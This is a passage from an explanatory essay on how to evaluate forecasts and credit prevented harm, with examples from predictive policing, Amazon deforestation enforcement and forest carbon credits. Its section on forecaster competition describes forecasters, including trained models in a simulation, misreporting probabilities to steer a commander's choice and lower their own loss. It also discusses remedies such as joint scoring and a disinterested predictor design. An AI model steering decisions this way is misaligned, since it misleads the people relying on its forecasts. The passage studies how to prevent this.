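The subtraction corrects for chance variation in the observed rate. In the drug case, a forecast of 100% now loses 0.01 on average and a forecast of 50% loses nothing, so the forecaster no longer gains by making extreme forecasts.

This score needs at least two outcomes for each forecast and action, and more for a precise estimate. If analysts pool different cells to get enough outcomes, a forecaster can score perfectly by giving every cell the city's average, which doesn't help commanders decide where to send patrols. The score also rewards the forecast that comes true under the current patrols, which in the burglary case is 40% rather than the untreated risk of 60%.

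### Making forecasters compete

Forecasters can instead give a separate probability for each possible action, but this lets them steer which action is chosen. Suppose a commander can send foot patrols, which leave a 50% chance of burglary, or cars, which leave a 75% chance. If the forecaster reports these probabilities honestly, the commander sends foot patrols and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster says 80% for foot patrols and 75% for cars, the commander sends cars and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. Burglary is then one and a half times as likely, but the forecast for cars is accurate, and the false forecast for foot patrols is never tested because the commander didn't send them.

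Boeken and colleagues discuss an example of this kind and prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can't prevent such manipulation in general. One solution is to pay forecasters for results the commander wants, such as fewer burglaries. This works if the commander can put a value on every result, which is harder when patrols also lead to unwanted stops and arrests.

Hudson's solution needs no such values. Two forecasters each give a probability for every action, and each one's score is the amount by which it beats the other. If both say 75% for cars, they tie, so neither gains by steering the commander toward cars. The commander also agrees to believe the more favorable forecast for each action. One honest forecast of 50% is then enough for the commander to choose foot patrols, and the rival who said 80% has a loss of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the honest forecaster. Hudson proves that,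 in equilibrium, the commander chooses the best action and both forecasters are honest about it. In the simulation, models trained this way did not learn to steer, and the same training reduced steering in a model that had already learned it.

The proof assumes that both forecasters have the same information. If one vendor has private data about car patrols, it can expect to beat its rival on those forecasts, so it gains by getting the commander to choose cars. Forecasts for actions not taken also remain largely unchecked unless the commander sometimes chooses at random. And the police have to pay for two forecasters. Joint scoring seems most promising for comparing vendors that use the same police records, but nobody should rely on it for patrols until it has worked outside a simulation.

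### Separating the forecaster from whoever acts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that keeps the effects of forecasts out of the training process. Developers train the forecaster on a fixed dataset and never reward or select a version for what happens after its forecasts are released. They may still add those events to a later dataset. Separate software decides which forecasts to release and how to act on them, using rules that people can inspect. If several forecasts would each come true if released, that software chooses among them.

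A police force could adopt much of this. Analysts would choose the model using old data, and commanders would write down how a forecast leads to a patrol. The force would not run five versions on the streets and keep the one with the best record, so it would lose some information about which version works best.

The separation removes a reason to steer events, but a model trained on patrolled weeks still learns the effects of those patrols. Bengio and colleagues prove that dangerous forecasters are unlikely under certain assumptions about training, but they don't present a finished system. Their argument also doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse an honest forecaster.

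### Vendors, agencies and reclassified crimes

Human forecasters and their customers have incentives that no scoring formula removes. A vendor wants to sell its product, an agency wants to show that it spent its money well, and officers may want to please their commanders.

| Who benefits | How results can look too good | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Reporting the best of several measures, periods or cities | Registering the measure, period and analysis in advance |
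| Agency | Counting outcomes that its own officers produce | Outcome data that the agency doesn't control |
| Officers and commanders | Filing burglaries as lesser crimes | Outsiders reclassifying a sample of reports |

A vendor that evaluates its own product can make it look good without falsifying anything, by choosing which results to report. In the invented city, patrols improved the Brier loss but lowered the flagged cells' share of burglaries, so the vendor could advertise the first figure and leave out the second. Even if its forecasts were useless, a vendor that tested ten unrelated measures would have about a 22% chance of finding at least one statistically significant improvement.

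Preregistration, publishing the analysis plan before the data come in, prevents most of this. In Los Angeles, several of the evaluators held stock in the company selling the algorithm. A registered plan would have made clear in advance whether the main result was the regression on patrol time or the comparison of randomly assigned days.

A registered plan is little use if it names a bad outcome measure. An agency that grades drug forecasts by arrests, for example, repeats the problem in the first worked case. The agency should choose the measure before it sees any forecasts, and whoever collects the outcome data should have nothing to gain from the result.

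Reclassification can distort even crime counts based on victims' reports, because officers decide how to classify each crime. Suppose patrols have no effect, and the flagged cells still have 30 burglaries a week. If officers file one in five as theft or vandalism, recorded burglary falls to 24, an apparent reduction of 20%. Assigning patrols at random doesn't remove this error if officers reclassify burglaries only in patrolled cells.

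An evaluator can check for misfiled burglaries by counting burglary, theft and vandalism together, since moving a crime between these categories leaves the total unchanged. Outsiders can also classify incidents from the original call logs, without knowing which cells had patrols. They have to start with every call that describes a break-in, because a sample of recorded burglaries would omit break-ins that officers filed as something else. If officers misfile 20% of break-ins in patrolled cells and 5% elsewhere, about 75 calls from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This check misses crimes that officers persuaded victims not to report, so a survey is still useful.

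Outside evaluators help with all of these problems if their pay doesn't depend on the result and neither the vendor nor the agency can stop publication. But an evaluator who hopes for another contract may still be reluctant to disappoint the client. The force should therefore also publish the raw counts for each condition, as Mohler and colleagues did in Los Angeles, so that anyone can check the result.

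## Working out how much harm was prevented and who gets the credit

Accurate counts don't settle who prevented the crimes that never happened. If burglary falls, the police chief may credit the patrols and the vendor may credit the software, and each may claim the whole fall. An evaluator first has to define what they are claiming:

prevented harm = E[H without the system] − E[H with the system].

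H is the total harm everywhere the system could have an effect, and E is the expected value. The total includes harm that moved, so a burglary that shifts from a patrolled street to the next town counts in both terms and cancels out. The evaluator also has to say which system the claim is about, because removing the forecast would have a different effect from removing the patrols.

### Why nobody can point to a prevented burglary

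In the invented city, a flagged cell has a 30% chance of a burglary, and a patrol halves that chance. Suppose officers patrol one of these cells for a week and there is no burglary. The records would look the same whether the forecast was a false alarm or the patrol deterred a burglar.

Across 100 such cells, about 70 would have no burglary even without a patrol, 15 have one despite the patrol, and the patrol prevents one in the other 15. So the patrol prevents a burglary in about 15 of the 85 cells that don't have one, or 18%. An evaluator can estimate that number by comparing patrolled cells with similar unpatrolled ones, but can't tell which 15 they are. Officers sometimes catch a burglar during a break-in, but most people who are deterred by seeing a police car leave no evidence that they had planned a burglary.

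Even the figure of 15 is net. If patrols prevented burglaries in 20 cells and pushed burglars into 5 others, the records would show the same 15 burglaries.

### Dividing the credit between the patrols and the forecast

Suppose the city currently patrols 100 cells that an analyst marks on a map. Only 36 of them are dangerous, compared with 80 of the cells that experienced officers picked in an earlier example. If a patrol halves burglary wherever it goes, the map's patrols prevent 36 × 0.15 + 64 × 0.025 = 7 burglaries a week.

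| Patrols | Burglaries in the city | Burglaries moved to the next town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Follow the analyst's map | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| Follow the forecast, and nothing moves | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Follow the forecast, and six burglaries move | 60 | 6 | 66 |

If no burglaries move elsewhere, forecast-directed patrols prevent 15 a week. The patrols get credit for 7, because the city would have prevented that many with the old map, and the forecast gets credit for the other 8. If 6 burglaries move to the next town, the total prevented falls to 9. The patrols' share is still 7, so the forecast's share is only 2. The city's records are identical in both cases, so in the second case a vendor paid according to them would get four times what it had earned.

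The patrols may also deserve credit for part of the 8, since a forecast prevents nothing if nobody acts on it. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each contributor adds across every possible order of joining. If nothing moves, the patrols add 7 when they come first and 15 when they come second, for an average of 11. The forecast adds 0 when it comes first and 8 when it comes second, for an average of 4.

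This is a reasonable way to share out a bonus, but it doesn't help with decisions. A city deciding whether to renew the software should use 8 burglaries, because that is how many fewer it would prevent if it went back to the map. If it is deciding whether to stop the patrols, it should use 15. It shouldn't add the two figures, because the total would be 23 and only 15 burglaries were prevented.

### The trial that would identify each share

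To measure both shares, the force can randomly assign each week to one of three conditions: no extra patrols, patrols that follow the map, or patrols that follow the forecast. Comparing the first two conditions gives the patrols' share, and comparing the last two gives the forecast's. For an 80% chance of detecting each effect, the trial needs about 23 weeks per condition if patrols prevent 7 burglaries, and about 16 if the forecast prevents 8 more.

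If six burglaries move to the next town, the forecast's true advantage is the difference between 68 and 66. Detecting that difference would take about 260 weeks under each condition, even before allowing for random variation in the next town's own burglaries.

The Los Angeles trial compared two maps but had no days without directed patrols, and the Pittsburgh trial had no second map, so neither can show how much of the prevented harm was due to the forecast and how much to the patrols. A police force could also add a fourth condition in which commanders see the forecast but send no extra patrols. This would test the assumption that the forecast prevents nothing by itself.

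### The 60,000 square kilometers of forest

One of the largest claims of prevented harm comes from Climate Policy Initiative, which estimates that monitoring and enforcement based on DETER, Brazil's satellite alert system, saved more than 59,500 square kilometers of Amazon forest from 2007 through 2011. It compares actual clearing in those years, 41,500 square kilometers, with an estimate of what would have happened if the policy had not changed. The estimate of forest saved builds on an early version of the cloud study by Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, *DETERring Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*.

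Together, the saved and cleared areas come to 101,000 square kilometers, or 20,200 a year. Brazil's annual survey had recorded about 25,000 a year from 2002 to 2004. Actual clearing then fell by roughly 16,700 a year, to about 8,300. By this estimate, DETER-based enforcement accounts for 11,900 of that drop, or about 70%, which is a large but believable share. The rest is attributed to other causes, such as farm prices and new protected areas.

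Climate Policy Initiative's second figure is much harder to believe. The group estimates that with no monitoring or enforcement, people would have cleared another 122,700 square kilometers. That implies total clearing of about 32,800 a year for five years, which is more than the highest annual total since records began in 1988, about 29,000 in 1995.

The likely reason is extrapolation, because a typical change in cloud cover removes about two fines from a municipality, while ending enforcement removes all of them. With the later estimate of 5% per fine, removing two fines raises clearing by 11% and removing ten raises it by 65%. Removing 40 would multiply clearing by more than seven, but clouds never remove that many, so the data can't confirm that figure.

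Later versions of the study differ on the total. According to one abstract of *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023), stricter enforcement prevented over 22,000 square kilometers of deforestation a year, almost twice the earlier estimate. The journal's published abstract gives no total, only the finding that monitoring and enforcement "effectively curb deforestation." The evidence for that finding is much stronger than the evidence for any total.

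The 60,000 figure also reflects the combined effect of the alerts and the inspectors who acted on them, much as the 15 burglaries reflect the combined effect of the forecast and the patrols. To isolate the effect of the alerts, an evaluator would need to know what the same inspectors would have achieved with the tips and intelligence they used before DETER.

The case for enforcement holds even if the estimate of forest saved is much too high. Climate Policy Initiative calculates that enforcement pays for itself if avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide is worth more than $0.76, compared with a commonly used price of $5. If enforcement saved only a sixth of the forest assumed, the break-even price would still be under $5.

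### What the 2026 deforestation figures can support

In October 2026, INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026) estimated that 3,335 square kilometers of the Brazilian Amazon were cleared in the year to July. This was 41.8% less than the 5,731 square kilometers cleared the year before, and the lowest total since 1988.

Other measures also show that clearing fell, but the size of the fall varies. DOL's *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai 36,87% no último ano* (2026) reported a fall of about 37%, based on INPE data available in August. A separate alert system, SAD, showed a 23% fall over the same 12 months, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Terras indígenas alcançam desmatamento zero em 60% dos territórios da Amazônia* (2026).

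Officials attribute the fall in deforestation to many things. In Crítica's *Desmatamento cai 41,8% na Amazônia e 23,8% no Cerrado em um ano* (2026), environment minister João Paulo Capobianco credits respect for science, public participation and cooperation with governors and mayors. The government also points to nearly 8,000 federal police inquiries into environmental crimes, 18 new conservation areas and recognition of 20 Indigenous territories. Sputnik Brasil's *Desmatamento atinge menor nível da série histórica na Amazônia e no Cerrado* (2026) adds 76,095 inspections by Ibama across the country. ABC News' *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (2026) emphasizes that the government restored penalties for clearing detected by satellite, which its predecessor had halted.

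Based on the cloud studies, enforcement probably contributed, but we can't tell from the official figures how much. The counts of inquiries and inspections cover 2023 to 2026 as a whole, so they don't show whether enforcement increased in the year when clearing fell by 41.8%. Many of the policies also changed under the same government at about the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

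The apparent saving also depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

| Baseline | Clearing per year (km²) | Apparent saving in the year to July 2026 (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous record low, 2012 | 4,571 | 1,236 |
| Year to July 2025 | 5,731 | 2,396 |
| Average under President Bolsonaro, 2019–2022 | about 11,250 | about 7,900 |

None of these baselines shows how much land would have been cleared in 2025–26 under different policies. A comparison with another region gets slightly closer. Clearing in the neighboring Cerrado savanna fell by 23.8% in the same year. If clearing in the Amazon had fallen at the same rate, the Amazon would have lost about 4,370 square kilometers, so the additional saving would be about 1,035 square kilometers. But the government also revived its plan to reduce clearing in the Cerrado, so this comparison may leave out savings that both regions owe to policy. If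 some farmers moved from the Amazon to the Cerrado, the comparison would instead overstate the saving.

Clearing is also only part of the harm. ABC News reports that wildfires, logging and drought have degraded about 40% of the Amazon, and that this damage has outpaced clear-cutting in recent years. If landowners switched from felling forest to burning or thinning it, the official total would fall by more than the actual harm.

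### How well Brazil chose its priority list

Choosing better places to inspect can save forest without more inspectors, just as the forecast prevented more burglaries than the map did with the same patrols. *Optimal Environmental Targeting in the Amazon Rainforest* (Assunção, McMillan and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much Brazil gained from its choice of places and how much more it could have gained.

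In 2008 the government put 36 of the Amazon's 524 municipalities on a priority list for closer monitoring and stricter penalties. It never published the exact rule, but the researchers could reproduce 98% of its decisions with two cutoffs. Listed municipalities had generally lost at least 2,137 square kilometers of forest in total and at least 222 in the previous three years. The list was therefore a simple forecast that clearing would continue where it had been worst.

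The researchers used a method called changes-in-changes to estimate what would have happened without the list. For each listed municipality, they found where its earlier rate of clearing ranked among unlisted municipalities, after adjusting for influences such as weather and prices. They then used the rate at the same rank among unlisted municipalities after 2008 as the counterfactual. For municipalities with rates outside the range of the unlisted ones, the method gives an upper and a lower limit instead of a single estimate.

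They find that the list reduced clearing in the listed municipalities by 43% in 2009 and 2010, saving 3,050 square kilometers of forest. It saved another 1,102 in neighboring municipalities with heavy deforestation, where landowners may have feared that theirs would be listed next. Climate Policy Initiative's figure of 59,500 square kilometers covers a period that includes these years, so adding this total of 4,152 to it would count some of the same forest twice.

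The researchers then searched for the list that would have led to the least clearing, given the same total area or number of municipalities. Carbon emissions were at least 12% higher under the actual list than under the best one, and over 30% higher under randomly chosen lists. By that measure, the government's simple rule achieved roughly 60% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. The researchers value the remaining improvement at more than $1.2 billion, about a third of the value of the actual list.

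The rule did fairly well because the places with the most clearing also responded most to enforcement. Listing one of the other municipalities would have had, on average, 10% to 14% of the effect of listing one that was chosen. The best list did better partly by avoiding land that was already protected and by spreading listed municipalities out, so that more neighbors were affected. Leaving out the effects on neighbors, the actual list's emissions were only about 5% above the best list's.

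Officials in 2008 could not have drawn up the best list, because it relies on effects that the researchers measured afterward. A real forecast would therefore have closed only part of the 12% gap. A fairer test would compare the government's list with one built from data available in 2007.

Assunção, McMillan and colleagues also estimate that the list's benefits were 31 times its cost, with $3.63 billion in avoided emissions against $117 million in agency budgets. The cost excludes farmers' lost income, which would have to exceed about $8,500 per hectare saved to cancel the benefit. The calculation also treats the forest as permanently saved. If ranchers cleared it ten years later, the list only delayed the emissions.

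### The $17.3 million saving in Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues projected that Los Angeles would save $17,258,801 a year if all its police divisions patrolled the algorithm's boxes. They multiplied the regression estimate of 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division by an average cost of about $3,676 per crime, 52 weeks and 21 divisions.

The article describes this as a saving to society, but the arithmetic matches police and court costs alone. Adding the costs to victims and offenders from the same source would raise the total to about $31 million. The police would not have $17 million more to spend, because their cost per crime is an average that includes salaries and buildings, and four fewer crimes a week in each division would not lead a force to cut its payroll.

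The total also includes savings that patrols would have achieved without the algorithm. By the same method, patrols that followed the analysts' maps would save $8.2 million, so the algorithm adds $9 million. The trial's standard errors make this estimate very uncertain too.

| Comparison | Projected annual saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's map against no directed patrols, from the regression | $17.3 million | $2.5 million to $32 million |
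| Algorithm's map against analysts' maps, from the regression | $9 million | −$14 million to $32 million |
| Algorithm's map against analysts' maps, from the randomly assigned days | about $2 million | −$12 million to $16 million |

A city deciding whether to buy the software should look at the last row, because it gives the relevant comparison and is based on the random assignment. However, it assumes that the three divisions in the trial represent the other 18.

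Mohler and colleagues don't deduct the cost of the patrols. In each division, officers spent an average of 617 minutes a day in the algorithm's boxes, which comes to about 79,000 hours a year across 21 divisions. If every car carried two officers and an officer's time was worth $100 an hour, the patrols would cost nearly $16 million a year. The officers patrolled between calls, so the true cost depends on what they would otherwise have done. Most of this cost cancels out in a comparison between two maps, since both need patrols.

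### Forest carbon credits: paying for a forecast

In the market for forest carbon credits, a project's income depends on a forecast of untreated risk. The project's developer forecasts how much forest people would clear without the project, which is called the baseline. The project earns credits for the difference between the baseline and actual clearing, and companies buy these credits to offset their own emissions. If the baseline is 1,000 hectares and people clear 400, the project earns credits for 600 hectares. But if people would have cleared only 500 hectares without the project, it saved 100.

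A developer therefore earns more by forecasting too much clearing. The project then appears to have worked, because clearing comes in below the forecast whether the project prevented it or the forecast was too high.

In 2020 Thales West and colleagues checked the baselines of 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon. For each project they built a "synthetic control", a mix of similar areas without projects, weighted so that their combined earlier deforestation matched the project area's. The baselines consistently exceeded deforestation in these controls, partly because deforestation had fallen across the Brazilian Amazon in the projects' early years. Projects could therefore earn credits for forest that Ibama had saved.

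West and other colleagues extended the work in 2023 to 26 projects in six countries. They found that most had not significantly reduced clearing, and that only about 6% of the credits the projects expected represented real reductions in emissions. Edward Mitchard and colleagues replied that the study had used unsuitable forest data, chosen poorly matched controls and made calculation errors, all of which biased it against the projects. (Mitchard co-founded a company that sells forest data to the carbon market.)

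Poor matching is a serious objection, because the estimate of what would have happened without a project comes entirely from the controls. But a project can work and still receive too many credits. Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues reported in 2022 that clearing was 47% lower in 40 projects than in matched areas over the first five years. Suppose people would have cleared 500 hectares without a project but clear 265 with it, which is also a 47% reduction. The project saves 235 hectares. If its baseline predicted 1,000 hectares of clearing, it would earn credits for 735, about three times as many as it saved.

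Verra, which runs the largest registry of such credits, introduced new rules in November 2023. It now supplies a clearing rate for the whole region and divides it among projects using a map of deforestation risk, whereas developers used to calculate their own baselines from reference areas they chose. This leaves developers much less room to inflate a baseline, but the regional rate still comes from past years. If a baseline assumed that clearing would continue at its 2024–25 rate, and clearing in the project area then fell by 41.8%, as it did across the Amazon, a project that had no effect would still earn credits for 41.8% of its baseline. Setting the baseline afterward, from clearing in comparable areas without projects, would avoid this, but developers would not know in advance how many credits to expect.

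### Counting wrongful stops and other costs

Patrols can also harm people, mostly in the neighborhoods where police spend the most time. Suppose that in the invented city, patrols that follow the forecast stop 40 more innocent people a week than patrols that follow the map, because the dangerous cells have busier streets. The software costs $3,000 a week, and each burglary costs society $6,700, close to the full cost that Mohler and colleagues list. Nobody knows what dollar value to put on a wrongful stop, so the evaluator tries two.

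| Net benefit of the forecast per week | A wrongful stop costs $200 | A wrongful stop costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast prevents 8 more burglaries than the map | $42,600 | $10,600 |
| Forecast prevents 2 more, because six moved | $2,400 | −$29,600 |

It is more useful to report the dollar value of harm per wrongful stop above which the forecast is no longer worth having. That value is about $1,265 if no burglaries move elsewhere and $260 if six do. City councilors can judge without a statistician whether being searched for no reason is worse than that.

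To make this calculation, the force has to record stops, searches and their results under every condition of the trial. Mohler and colleagues did not collect detailed logs of what officers did in Los Angeles, so nobody can tell how many people the patrols stopped there or whether that number differed between the two maps.

The account should also include side benefits if the evidence for them is good enough. Araujo and colleagues' total for homicides prevented by DETER is too unreliable for the main calculation, so an evaluator should report it separately.

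A positive total can also hide an unfair division of benefits and harms. The people police wrongly stop may not be the ones who avoid a burglary, and residents of the next town get six more burglaries without having any say. The evaluator should therefore report burglaries, stops and patrol hours separately for flagged cells, other cells and neighboring towns. If the patrols deter burglars by being visible, a force might then keep them but restrict searches.

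### Reporting a range

Suppose the three-condition trial runs each condition for 52 weeks and records an average of 68 burglaries a week with the map and 60 with the forecast. The 95% interval for the difference is about 5 to 11 burglaries a week. This accounts for chance but not for burglaries that moved elsewhere. If the evaluator thinks zero to six burglaries moved each week, the forecast's net effect could range from one more burglary a week to 11 fewer.

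The evaluator should publish both ranges and explain what widened the second. More weeks of the same trial would narrow the first range, but only records from the next town would reduce the uncertainty about displacement. Bogotá's experiment had the same problem on a larger scale and couldn't establish whether crime across the city had fallen or risen.

A city may have to decide before anyone can narrow the range. Facing the same problem, Assunção, McMillan and colleagues chose the list of municipalities whose worst case had the least clearing. A city applying that rule to the four cases in the table of wrongful stops would keep the analyst's map, because the forecast could cost it $29,600 a week. A city that thought the four cases equally likely would adopt the forecast, for an expected net benefit of $6,500 a week. The four cases differ only in displacement and the price of a stop, so the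 city could start by asking the next town for its burglary records to look for displacement.
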